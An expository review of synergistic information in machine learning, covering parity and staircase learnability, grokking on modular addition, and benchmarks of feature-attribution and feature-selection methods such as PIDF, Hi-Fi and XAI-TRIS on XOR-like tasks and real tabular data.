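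The type of network matters too. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and *multi-layer perceptrons* (MLPs), plain layered networks, on parities of about half the input bits, with some of the labels wrong. The transformers did better with wrong labels, while the MLPs did better on long parities and improved steadily with more data. More data could hurt the transformers. A transformer trained on 8,000 examples for 10,000 steps did better than one twice as wide trained on 240,000 examples for 20,000 steps. The larger dataset slowed learning so much that even training accuracy stayed low. The effect shrank but did not vanish when Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data. The comparison between architectures is less secure, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

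### Staircase functions

Adding simpler terms to a parity can make it much easier to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare the three-bit parity x₁x₂x₃ with the *staircase function* x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Both depend on the same three of the d inputs. A method that fits weights to a fixed set of features needs on the order of d³ examples for either. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent can learn the staircase, but not the parity, from a number of examples proportional to d.

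The staircase gives the network something to learn at each stage. The target correlates with x₁, so the network first learns to respond to x₁. A neuron that responds to x₁ can then detect x₁x₂, because the effect of x₂ on the target depends on x₁. Once the network represents x₁x₂, it can find x₃ the same way.

The table compares what the inputs reveal about each function when they are independent and fair.

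| Known inputs | Parity, bits | Parity, variance explained | Staircase, bits | Staircase, variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0% | 0.31 | 33% |
| x₂ | 0 | 0% | 0.31 | 0% |
| x₃ | 0 | 0% | 0.31 | 0% |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0% | 0.81 | 67% |
| All three | 1 | 100% | 1.81 | 100% |

The three inputs to the staircase supply a total of 0.93 bits separately and 1.81 bits together, a surplus of 0.88 bits. The parity has a slightly larger surplus, 1 bit, but is far harder to learn. The difficulty depends on whether smaller groups of inputs already explain some of the target, not on the amount of synergy.

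Abbe and colleagues turn this into a general condition. A function has the *merged-staircase property* if one can order its product terms so that each adds at most one new input. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property because the single terms introduce every input before the product. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ lacks it because x₃x₄ adds two new inputs. The condition is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d, and sufficient except in rare symmetric cases. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks trained on each example once.

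*The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the contrast to normally distributed inputs. It assigns each function an exponent that determines how fast the number of examples needed grows with d. An r-way parity has exponent r and needs about d^(r/2) examples, while staircase parities have an exponent of at most 1.

### Intermediate steps and depth

A teacher can also supply the missing lower steps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that revealing one of the bits in a three-bit parity leaves a two-bit parity. A network can learn the two-bit parity from a number of examples roughly proportional to the input length.

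*Learning through Internalization* (2026) trains a simplified one-layer transformer with the running parity of the relevant bits as extra supervision. Each running value is the XOR of the previous value and one new bit, so the model never has to discover a combination of more than two values. Training then removes the intermediate values a few at a time, until the model outputs the final parity directly. The extra supervision makes the task learnable, even though the inputs still carry the same single bit of synergy about the label.

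Some functions require a network with many layers to climb the steps. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study functions whose long products are built from shorter ones. With eight inputs, an example is a weighted sum of these terms:

- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

Single inputs explain none of the variance, but pairs of inputs explain some. A network can learn the pairs in one layer, multiply them into groups of four in the next, and so on, which takes one extra layer each time the number of inputs doubles. Ren and colleagues prove that such a network can learn these functions efficiently. They also prove that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot even approximate these functions as the number of inputs grows, if its activation functions are smooth and its weights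 are not too large. Their training method builds the network one layer at a time, so they have not shown that ordinary gradient descent would learn the functions.

### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition is a purely synergistic task with many possible answers. The target is the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number, often 97. If a and b are independent and uniform, then for any value of a, all 97 results are equally likely. Each addend alone gives 0 bits of information about the result, and the two together give log₂ 97 ≈ 6.6 bits. XOR is the same task with 2 in place of 97.

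Networks trained on part of the addition table often show *grokking*, a late jump from memorizing the training examples to answering new ones correctly. A limited training set can encourage memorization. If it contains 40% of the table, each value of a appears with only about 39 of the 97 results, so a seems to carry about 1.3 bits of information about the result. That information is misleading on the remaining examples, where each value of a occurs only with the results it lacked in training.

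*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that networks make continuous progress towards the general solution before their accuracy on new examples jumps. Networks trained on parity also change gradually before the jump, and Barak and colleagues observed grokking on parities when they trained with few examples.

Riedl and Rosas conjecture that grokking is a transition from redundancy to synergy. They reason that redundant and unique information produce strong gradients early in training, whereas synergistic information produces almost no gradient until the network finds a coordinated set of weights. They predict that synergy will rise abruptly when the network starts to generalize, and that penalizing higher-order dependencies will delay generalization without affecting memorization.

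The main evidence so far comes from Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*. They trained small networks on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, grouped the 250 hidden neurons into ten clusters, and calculated the O-information of every combination of clusters during training. They used the most negative value as the synergy score and the most positive as the redundancy score.

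With a weak penalty on large weights, redundancy was high and synergy low at first. Redundancy then fell while synergy rose, after which both fell and then rose again. In the last phase, accuracy on new examples improved while synergy fell and redundancy rose. A stronger penalty removed the mid-training dip in both measures and shortened the delay before generalization. Networks with a very strong penalty never generalized and had lower synergy throughout.

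These results support only part of the conjecture. Synergy did rise before the network generalized, but it was falling as accuracy improved, and Clauw and colleagues suggest that the network was discarding combinations it no longer needed. The measure also concerns dependence among hidden neurons, with no target, so it differs from the synergy between the addends and the result, which is 6.6 bits throughout training because it is a property of the task. Clauw and colleagues also estimated the O-information with a Gaussian method, which misses XOR-type synergy.

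Clauw and colleagues also tested whether the synergistic neurons matter by training them with all other neurons set to zero. These smaller networks still learned to generalize, in one case sooner than the full network. But the other neurons did not do much worse when trained alone, so the test does not show that synergy was the cause. Clauw and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary.

### Synergy in small networks that learn several tasks

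In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) measured how synergy inside a network changes with the task. They treated two neurons in a layer as the features and the whole next layer as the target. With the MMI measure of redundancy, a pair's synergy is the information the two neurons together provide about the next layer, minus the information the more informative neuron provides alone. They averaged this over pairs and divided by the mutual information, so their figures are proportions. Williams and Beer's measure gave similar results, but neither measure gives the lower end of the range of possible synergy.

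They first trained networks with two layers of ten neurons on either XOR or COPY, a task whose label is the first input. They applied *dropout*, which switches off random neurons at each training step. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks, presumably because a network that may lose any neuron has to store important information in several. It also reduced the information that the network took from the input on COPY, including information about the irrelevant second bit, but not on XOR, where both bits matter.

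Proca and colleagues then removed neurons permanently from the trained networks. Performance fell more when they removed the most synergistic neurons first than when they removed the least synergistic first. With dropout, a COPY network could lose over half its neurons without harm, but an XOR network remained sensitive to the loss of synergistic ones. Proca and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because synergistic neurons carry more information in total, are needed to combine the inputs, or carry information that is easier to destroy.

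The next experiments used Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional world. An agent saw barriers made of wall or cardboard, which stood for 0 and 1, and had to move forwards or backwards to reach a reward, depending on the barriers' XOR. When agents that had learned two-bit XOR then trained on three-bit XOR, their synergy increased, even though they did not fully master the new task. When the new task kept two barriers but placed the reward further away, the agents learned it and their synergy did not change significantly. The increase therefore came with the extra input rather than with further training alone.

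The last experiments trained ten-neuron networks, which had a simple memory, on pairs of decision tasks. In each task, the network had to identify which of two signals was stronger. The signals came through one of two channels, and in some tasks the network also had to ignore signals in the other channel. Training on both tasks at once produced more synergy when the tasks used different channels than when they used the same one. Networks that learned the different-channel tasks one after the other partly forgot the earlier task and had less synergy than networks trained on both at once.

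This may be because the network also received a bit identifying the current task, a detail given in the preprint (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2022). When both channels carry signals, this bit determines which one the network should use. In a one-bit version, the answer is A if the task bit is 0 and B if it is 1. If all three bits are fair and independent, A and B each supply 0.19 bits about the answer alone, the task bit alone supplies none, and the three together supply 1 bit. Switching between channels is therefore itself a synergistic problem, which does not arise when two tasks use the same channel.

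The experiments link synergy to combining inputs in three quite different settings. But each network had only tens of neurons, and Proca and colleagues leave open whether larger networks behave the same way. Later studies measure synergy between the attention heads of language models.

### Whether synergistic functions generalize better

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, by Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, argues that synergistic functions generalize better, which may be surprising if synergy is hard to learn. The paper builds on the *information bottleneck*, the idea that a good representation keeps information about the label and discards the rest of the input.

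The paper defines the synergy of N features as

Syn = I(X₁,…,X_N;Y) − (1/N) Σ [I(X₋ᵢ;Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y)],

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the features except Xᵢ. For two features this is the net synergy. With more features, it also depends on how many are irrelevant. If the label is the XOR of two features and the other N − 2 do nothing, the formula gives 2/N. The same XOR scores 1 bit with two features and 0.02 bits with a hundred.

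The theoretical argument treats a function f as combining the input X with independent noise ε. If two functions have the same total information, I(f;X,ε), the one with more net synergy has, by definition, a smaller sum I(f;X) + I(f;ε). The paper argues that both terms harm generalization, because a large I(f;X) indicates memorization and a large I(f;ε) indicates sensitivity to noise.

XOR shows a weakness in this second step, because an output can carry little information about the noise alone and still be sensitive to it. If f is the correct label XORed with a random noise bit, then I(f;X) and I(f;ε) are both zero and the net synergy is as high as possible. But f flips whenever the noise bit flips, and it is right only half the time.

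A synthetic test compared three functions of noisy inputs two to ten bits long: a single bit, the XOR of two bits, and the parity of all the bits. The more synergistic functions shared less information with both the noise and the clean input, as they must for the argument to hold. The test used no neural network, so it does not measure generalization.

The main empirical evidence comes from image classifiers of eight depths, from 20 to 110 layers, trained on the CIFAR-10 collection with random crops and flips. For each one, Westphal and colleagues trained a second network to predict the classifier's outputs from the uncropped, unflipped images. They measured synergy as the share of the output that this second network could not predict. Classifiers with more synergy had a smaller gap between training and test performance, with a correlation of −0.79.

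That correlation does not show that combining image features helps. The measured synergy is between the image and the random crop or flip, not between pixels, and it includes any information that the crop or flip supplies by itself. The measure would also increase if the second network were poor at its task. A smaller gap does not imply better test performance either, since a classifier can narrow the gap by doing worse on its training data.

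The paper also tracks its synergy-based quantities while networks train normally. For five activation functions, it reports a compression phase, in which the information available from single features and from all but one feature declines. The original information bottleneck showed this phase for only one. For the image classifiers, the result depends on how one estimates the information. The main analysis sorts 50 summary features of 5,000 images into 30 bins each. This allows so many combinations that almost every image has a unique one, so the features will appear to determine the target in a frequency count whether or not they do. When Westphal and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other estimators, neither gave interpretable results for these classifiers.

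### From constructed tasks to real ones

Constructed tasks help identify causes because the designer can change one thing at a time. Parity and the staircase have the same longest term, but only the staircase also has shorter terms, so the difference in learning must come from those. These experiments can't measure how often real tasks resemble parity, because the designer chose how much synergy to include.

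Exact parity is probably rare. It hides its relevant bits completely only when the bits are independent and balanced, and real features are seldom balanced. If each bit is +1 three quarters of the time, each relevant bit in a four-bit parity has a correlation of 0.11 with the label, while irrelevant bits still have none. Gradient descent can use a signal of that size. Real targets may also contain lower-order terms, as staircases do. Masking experiments on language models test for this kind of hierarchy directly.

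Because parity is hard to learn, trained networks are also harder to study. If a network makes little use of some combination of features, the data may contain no synergy between them, or training may have failed to find it. Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent tasks such as language processing and program writing contain parity-like subtasks. A network stuck on a plateau in learning such a subtask would behave the same as one trained on data without it.

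## Tests of attribution and feature selection where the answer is known

Researchers who generate their own data know which features determine the target, so they can check whether a scoring method finds them. XOR is an obvious first test because its two inputs are equally necessary and neither is useful alone.

### XGBoost's importance score on XOR

In *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020), Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on 10,000 examples of XOR with fair input bits. The classifier made no errors on its validation data, but its built-in importance score, *gain*, gave almost all the credit to one of the two inputs.

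The cause is greedy splitting, in which a decision tree divides the data on one feature at a time, each time choosing the split that most improves its predictions. Gain attributes each improvement to the feature used in that split.

1. At the top of the tree, neither input helps except by chance. Chance patterns in 10,000 examples typically let a single input explain about 0.01% of the variance. The tree splits on whichever input has the larger chance advantage.
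2. Within each half of the data, the other input now determines the output. Splitting on it removes all the remaining error, so it receives nearly all the credit.

The scores therefore reflect the order of the splits. If the sample contained exactly equal numbers of the four input pairs, splitting on either input first would not help, and a tree that split only when the split brought an improvement would learn nothing.

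Fryer and colleagues compared gain with several other scores.

| Score | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost gain | 1 | 0 |
| SHAP | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Distance correlation with the output, each input alone | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values of distance correlation | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Improvement over guessing by XGBoost trained on that input alone | 0 | 0 |

*Distance correlation* measures dependence and, unlike ordinary correlation, is zero only when the variables are independent. It is 0 for each input alone and 0.53 for the pair. The Shapley formula correctly divides the 0.53 equally between the two inputs, and SHAP also correctly gives them equal credit.

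### Selecting features by individual association

Many procedures for *feature selection*, which reduces a dataset to the features worth keeping, rank features by their individual mutual information with the target. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, use partial information decomposition to explain what this ranking misses. For two features,

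I(X₁;Y) = U₁ + R
I(X₁;Y|X₂) = U₁ + S.

Conditional mutual information is a better guide than the individual score to what X₁ would add once X₂ is in the set. Unlike the individual score, it includes synergy and excludes information that X₂ already supplies.

Wollstadt and colleagues built a *forward selection* procedure on this measure. It starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one with the highest conditional mutual information given those already selected. It stops adding features when the best remaining score is no higher than shuffled data would produce by chance, then removes any that have become redundant.

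In one example, the target depends on a hidden signal F. The first candidate feature, X₁, is F plus a little noise. The second, X₂, is a poorer copy of F, and the third is the noise in X₁. The selection procedure picks X₁ first and then the noise, which is independent of the target but helps recover F from X₁. It rejects X₂ because X₁ already provides the information X₂ has about the target. Ranking the features by their individual association with the target would have put X₂ second and the noise last.

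Forward selection still fails on XOR. Before any feature has been selected, conditional mutual information equals ordinary mutual information, so both inputs score zero and the procedure stops. Wollstadt and colleagues acknowledge that it misses purely synergistic features. The first feature selected must be informative alone, much as networks rely on the lower terms of a staircase function to learn the higher ones.

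One remedy is to test pairs, as Krishnamoorthy's tabular classifier does. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and testing pairs cannot detect a three-bit parity. Another is to start with every feature and remove those that contribute nothing. Removing either XOR input would lose the whole bit, so this method keeps both. But it has to estimate the joint information of many features, which requires much more data.

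### PIDF

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, propose a method called PIDF that works backwards from the full set. It gives each feature Fᵢ three numbers:

- *Mutual information* is what Fᵢ supplies alone, I(Fᵢ;Y).
- *Feature-wise synergy* is the largest net synergy between Fᵢ and any set of the other features, where the empty set counts as zero.
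- *Feature-wise redundancy* is the feature-wise synergy minus the net synergy between Fᵢ and all the other features together.

The sum of the first two is the most that Fᵢ can add to any set of features. Subtracting the third from that sum gives what Fᵢ adds to all the other features.

Suppose the target is F₀ XOR F₁ and a third feature, F₂, is a copy of F₀. F₂ can replace F₀, so a score based on removing F₀ would be zero. PIDF gives F₀ 0 bits of mutual information, 1 bit of synergy and 1 bit of redundancy, which shows that F₀ is useful in combination and also replaceable.

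Searching every set of features would take too long, so PIDF uses a shortcut for each feature Fᵢ:

1. Calculate the mutual information between Fᵢ and the target.
2. Rank the other features by how much information they share with Fᵢ, starting with the highest.
3. Go through the ranking and remove each feature whose presence reduces what Fᵢ adds. Count the reduction towards the redundancy of Fᵢ.
4. Calculate the net synergy between Fᵢ and the features that remain. This is its feature-wise synergy.

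To select features, PIDF first keeps every feature that adds something to all the others. It then considers the rest in descending order of mutual information plus synergy, and adds each one unless it shares information with a feature already selected.

In one test, F₁ and F₂ are fair bits, F₀ is their sum, and the target equals F₀. The definitions give these values in bits.

| Feature | Mutual information | Synergy | Redundancy |
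|---|---|---|---|
| F₀ | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| F₁ and F₂, each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

No feature passes the first stage, because the other two can always replace it. In the second stage, F₀ comes first with a total of 1.5 bits. PIDF then rejects F₁ and F₂ because they share information with F₀, which leaves F₀ alone as the smallest sufficient set.

Westphal and colleagues ran PIDF on eight synthetic datasets and compared it with Wollstadt's forward selection, TERC and permutation importance. TERC, an earlier method from Westphal's group, removes features one at a time if losing them makes almost no difference. Permutation importance shuffles one feature at a time and measures how much a trained model's performance falls. The table shows how many of the right features each method selected, with any wrong ones in brackets.

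| Dataset | Right features | PIDF | Forward selection | TERC | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits and a copy of one | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| XOR | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of two bits, and the bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (2) | 1 (2) |
| Noisy signal, poorer copy and suppressor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Whether three bits are equal, with three copies of one bit | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
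| Whether three bits are equal, with a copy of each | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 (3) |
| Simulated causal graph | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (3) |
| Simulated genes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

PIDF made no mistakes. Forward selection failed on exactly the three datasets where no feature is informative alone. TERC failed only on the sum, where it kept the two bits instead of the single feature that replaces them.

The tests used at most six features. Westphal and colleagues designed three of them to expose weaknesses in existing methods. Each dataset with six features and 1,000 examples took about 45 minutes on a graphics processor, and the running time grows with the square of the number of features. A faster version takes about a tenth of the time but gives only relative values.

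The shortcut also assumes that other features never combine synergistically to reproduce the information in Fᵢ. The sum dataset violates this assumption, since two bits are synergistic about their sum. PIDF still chose correctly there, but it fails on a slightly different example. Let A and B be fair bits, let the features be A, B and A + B, and let the target be the pair (A,B). Any two features determine the target, so none passes the first stage. PIDF then selects A + B, which has the most information about the target, and rejects A and B because each shares information with A + B, so the selection supplies only 1.5 of the target's 2 bits.

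### Hi-Fi and its extension to classification

The Hi-Fi method also gives each feature three numbers, but it originally measured prediction error instead of information. Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, start from a standard removal score called LOCO, for "leave one covariate out". It is the reduction in mean squared error from adding a feature to all the others. Hi-Fi calculates the same reduction for different sets of other features and looks for the smallest and largest values:

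- *Unique* contribution: the smallest reduction.
- *Redundant* contribution: the reduction when the feature is used alone, minus the smallest.
- *Synergistic* contribution: the largest reduction, minus the reduction when the feature is used alone.

The test target was Y = a₁ + b₁ + c + d₁d₂ plus a little noise. In place of a₁ and b₁, the model received two stand-ins for each. The stand-ins a₂ and a₃ have correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with a₁ and −0.5 with each other. The stand-ins b₂ and b₃ have the same correlations with b₁ but +0.5 with each other. If every source has unit variance, these correlations imply the following values.

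| Feature | Alone | LOCO | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.31 |
| a₃ | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.31 |
| b₂ | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 |
| b₃ | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.09 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d₁ and d₂, each | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hi-Fi's estimates had the same pattern. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues point out that the synergy between a₂ and a₃ comes from their correlation and would vanish if they were independent, whereas the synergy between d₁ and d₂ comes from the product. Hi-Fi reports both as synergy, so its output does not distinguish the two.

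*Information-theoretic quantification of high-order feature effects in classification problems* (Lazic, Barà and colleagues, 2026) extended Hi-Fi to categorical targets. It replaced the reduction in error with conditional mutual information, estimated from the distances between neighbouring data points. In one test, two features had a correlation of 0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other. Each feature alone had the same distribution in both classes, so all the information was synergistic. With 1,000 examples per class, the estimates were close to the true values in this test and in a more complex system with six features.

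Which features count as synergistic also depends on whether their contribution is measured by error or by information. In another test, the class was the number of these three conditions that held: X₁X₂ is positive, X₃ is positive, and X₄ is positive. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the others. X₃ provides 0.31 bits alone and 1 bit once the other features are known, so more than two thirds of its contribution is synergistic. Measured by explained variance, it contributes 0.25 units in both cases and has no synergy. The estimates showed the expected synergy for all four features, but less of it with 300 samples than with 1,000. Estimates based on frequency counts have the opposite bias and show too much synergy in small samples.

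PIDF and Hi-Fi define synergy identically, because the net synergy between a feature and a set is what the feature adds to the set minus what it supplies alone. Lazic and colleagues nevertheless describe PIDF's components as different in nature from those of Hi-Fi, their own method. The two methods differ in how they define redundancy. Hi-Fi counts only information that the feature supplies alone, while PIDF also counts synergistic information that another feature could replace. The table applies both definitions to some simple cases, in bits.

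| Feature | PIDF: alone, synergy, redundancy | Hi-Fi: unique, synergy, redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| One of two copies of the target | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| XOR input | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| XOR input that has a copy | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| One of two independent bits | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| One feature from the copied bit with an XOR | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The last two rows are the same because both methods rely on net synergy, which is zero in both cases.

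The search procedures also differ. Hi-Fi adds features one at a time, so it finds XOR but not three-bit parity, where a feature's contribution is still zero after one other feature is added to the set. PIDF starts from the full set and finds both. An exhaustive Hi-Fi search would also find parity. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues report that exhaustive and stepwise searches agreed on the datasets they analysed.

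### Images with XOR labels and suppressors

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a larger benchmark for attribution methods. Each of its datasets has 40,000 grey images of 64 by 64 pixels, with T and L shapes made of four square blocks. The shapes determine the label in one of four ways:

- *Linear*: a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right the other.
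- *Multiplicative*: the positions are the same, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it.
- *Moving*: the T or L can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations.
- *XOR*: both shapes appear in every image, each either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether their signs match.

In the XOR images, each shape is positive half the time in both classes, so no single pixel gives any information about the class.

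The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors because it gives neighbouring pixels similar noise. A model can use a pixel just outside a shape to estimate the noise inside the shape and subtract it.

Clark and colleagues trained plain and convolutional networks, plus a linear classifier for the linear task. The networks were at least 99.9% accurate on the XOR images. The researchers then applied sixteen attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, to correctly classified images. One measure is the share of total credit that falls on the shapes. The two shapes in an XOR image cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels before their edges are blurred, so credit spread evenly over the image would score about 12.5%. A second measure is how far the credit would have to move to match the shapes.

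No method was best in every test. Most scores were lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise, as expected if the methods assign importance to suppressors. With smoothed noise, a simple edge detector that ignores the model beat nearly every attribution method on the XOR and moving tasks. Sharp shapes on a smooth background are easy to find without knowing what the model does, so this result doesn't make edge detection a good explanation. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two earlier methods designed partly to deal with suppressors, did best on XOR but less well when the shapes moved.

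*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) used the same benchmark to test a correction called PatternLocal. PatternLocal builds on a method for linear models that scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output instead of by its weight. In the earlier suppressor example, the model X₁ − X₂ gives the two features weights of 1 and −1, but X₂ has no covariance with the output, so its corrected score is zero. PatternLocal first fits a linear approximation to the model around one input, as LIME does, and then calculates each feature's covariance with that approximation's output, giving more weight to training examples near the input.

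Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate PatternLocal with a version of XOR with a suppressor. The class depends on whether two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is independent noise, so the best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The product's slopes in the three features are s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂. For s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1 they are −1, 1 and 2, so the suppressor, x₃, gets the largest score. PatternLocal changes the scores to −1, 1 and 0, up to a common factor. Using the class label in place of the approximation's output would not work, because the label has no covariance with any of the three features.

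The derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, although the method is supposed to be local. In a very narrow neighbourhood, weighting by distance alone makes the features almost uncorrelated, so the scores move back towards the original slopes. The neighbourhood must therefore be wide enough to preserve the correlation between the suppressor and the other features.

On the image benchmark, PatternLocal beat all the other methods on the XOR and moving tasks, except that edge detectors did as well or better when the shapes moved over smoothed noise. In examples from a second dataset, brain scans with artificial lesions, PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME did, and the edge detectors failed. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings to match the true shapes on separate validation images. This made the comparison fair, but a user with real data has no true shapes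 to tune against.

### Whether a suppressor deserves credit

The benchmarks differ on whether a method should credit a suppressor. In XAI-TRIS, any credit to a suppressor is a false positive. In the PIDF tests, selecting the suppressor in the noisy-signal dataset from Wollstadt and colleagues counts as a true positive, so a method that treats suppressors the same way cannot get a perfect score on both.

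Clark and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is associated with the target, statistically or by construction. They argue that users often expect an explanation to identify features related to the outcome. Gjølbye and colleagues give the example of a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a sensor in an unaffected region to cancel noise. A doctor who saw both regions highlighted could wrongly conclude that both were involved in the seizures.

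The case for crediting the suppressor is that the model's predictions depend on it. An engineer who disconnected the second sensor because its score was zero would make the predictions worse. In the earlier example with a signal bit and a noise bit, removing the suppressor reduces the available information from 1 bit to 0.5. A feature with a PatternLocal score of zero can therefore still affect the prediction.

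A doctor looking for signs of disease and an engineer asking which inputs the model needs may get different answers about the same feature, and both answers can be correct.

The shape pixels in the XOR images of XAI-TRIS are individually no more associated with the class than suppressors are, so statistical association alone cannot determine which pixels should count as important. The shape pixels count as important only because of how the images were generated, and the same data can be generated in more than one way. Suppose Y is a one-bit message, N is a random key, and the features are X₁ = Y XOR N and X₂ = N. X₁ contains the encrypted message and X₂ contains only noise, so X₂ is a suppressor. But X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and Y is their XOR, so the data have exactly the same distribution as the standard XOR example, in which both inputs are equally important. No method can distinguish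 the two cases from the data and a trained model alone; the user has to know how the data were generated.

Reporting association and usefulness separately avoids part of the dispute. For the suppressor in the two-bit example, PIDF gives 0 bits of mutual information and 0.5 bits of synergy, which answers both the doctor's question and the engineer's.

Comparing importance in the data with importance in the model can also expose a faulty model. Fryer and colleagues fitted an ordinary linear regression to the target X₁ + X₂ + 5X₃X₄X₅ plus noise, where X₄ and X₅ are fair bits that switch the effect of X₃ on or off. X₃ averages zero, so X₄ and X₅ have no linear correlation with the target and the regression gives them almost no weight. They computed Shapley values of distance correlation and found that the predictions depended more on X₃, and less on X₄ and X₅, than the true values did. When they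 added the product X₃X₄X₅ to the model, the differences were no longer significant.

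## How much synergy real datasets contain

Researchers have used two methods to measure synergy in datasets that were not designed to contain it. The first is to estimate mutual information directly. This measures synergy itself, but the estimates become unreliable with many features or few examples. The second is to compare a model that can combine features with one that cannot. This works with many features, but it detects functional interactions rather than synergy, and only the interactions that the model learns.

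### Net synergy between table columns

Krishnamoorthy estimates net synergy for pairs of table columns in a classifier called IAIML. The method divides each column into four bins with equal numbers of examples, counts how often each of the 16 combinations of bins occurs with each label, and calculates net synergy from the counts. One version, IAIML-A, then takes the best pairs and adds the sum, product, signed difference and absolute difference of their two columns as new features. The other version, IAIML-R, includes both columns of the best pairs in a search for patterns, such as one column being high while the other is low.

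Krishnamoorthy tested both versions on 24 real datasets, on subjects such as credit, marketing and health, and on 16 synthetic ones. The comparison included two *boosted-tree* methods, XGBoost and LightGBM, which can combine any number of features. It also included the *Explainable Boosting Machine* (EBM), which adds up one curve per feature and one surface for each of a limited set of feature pairs. EBM is therefore not purely additive, and the difference between its score and those of boosted trees mainly reflects combinations of three or more features. The table gives the average AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

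| Model | 24 real datasets | 16 synthetic datasets |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 0.9295 |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 0.9350 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 0.9301 |
| IAIML-R | 0.9002 | 0.9259 |
| IAIML-A | 0.8980 | 0.9151 |

On the real datasets, all five averages lie within 1.2 points of each other. LightGBM scored higher than EBM on 11 datasets, EBM scored higher on 10, and they tied on 3. LightGBM's largest lead was on wine quality, where it scored 0.910 and EBM scored 0.857, so higher-order combinations may matter there.

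IAIML beat every other model on three small medical datasets, by at most about one point. Krishnamoorthy attributes this partly to combinations such as glucose with insulin, and partly to compact models doing better when data are scarce. The synergy scores are unreliable on datasets this small. With four bins per column and two labels, sampling error adds about 0.04 bits to the net synergy in the hepatitis dataset, which has 155 patients. That dataset also has 171 pairs of columns, and picking the highest-scoring pairs favours those whose scores are inflated by chance.

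The synthetic results show what the score can and cannot detect. On a dataset with two interacting pairs hidden among 100 features, IAIML-A reached 0.960, EBM 0.956, and XGBoost 0.881. On a modular arithmetic task, IAIML-A fell to 0.710 because none of its four formulas fits the pattern, but IAIML-R reached 0.997. On a task built from three-feature parities, every model scored between 0.50 and 0.52.

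In a separate test, choosing pairs by net synergy rather than by the information each column supplies alone raised the average AUC from 0.853 to 0.902. Both averages combine real and synthetic datasets, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the real ones.

### Additive models against models with interactions

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, made a cleaner comparison by training EBM with and without its pair terms on six datasets, so that only the features' ability to interact changed. The table shows prediction error for the first three datasets, where lower is better, and AUC for the other three.

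| Dataset | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (error) | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| Californian house prices (error) | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.838 |
| Adult income (AUC) | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.823 |

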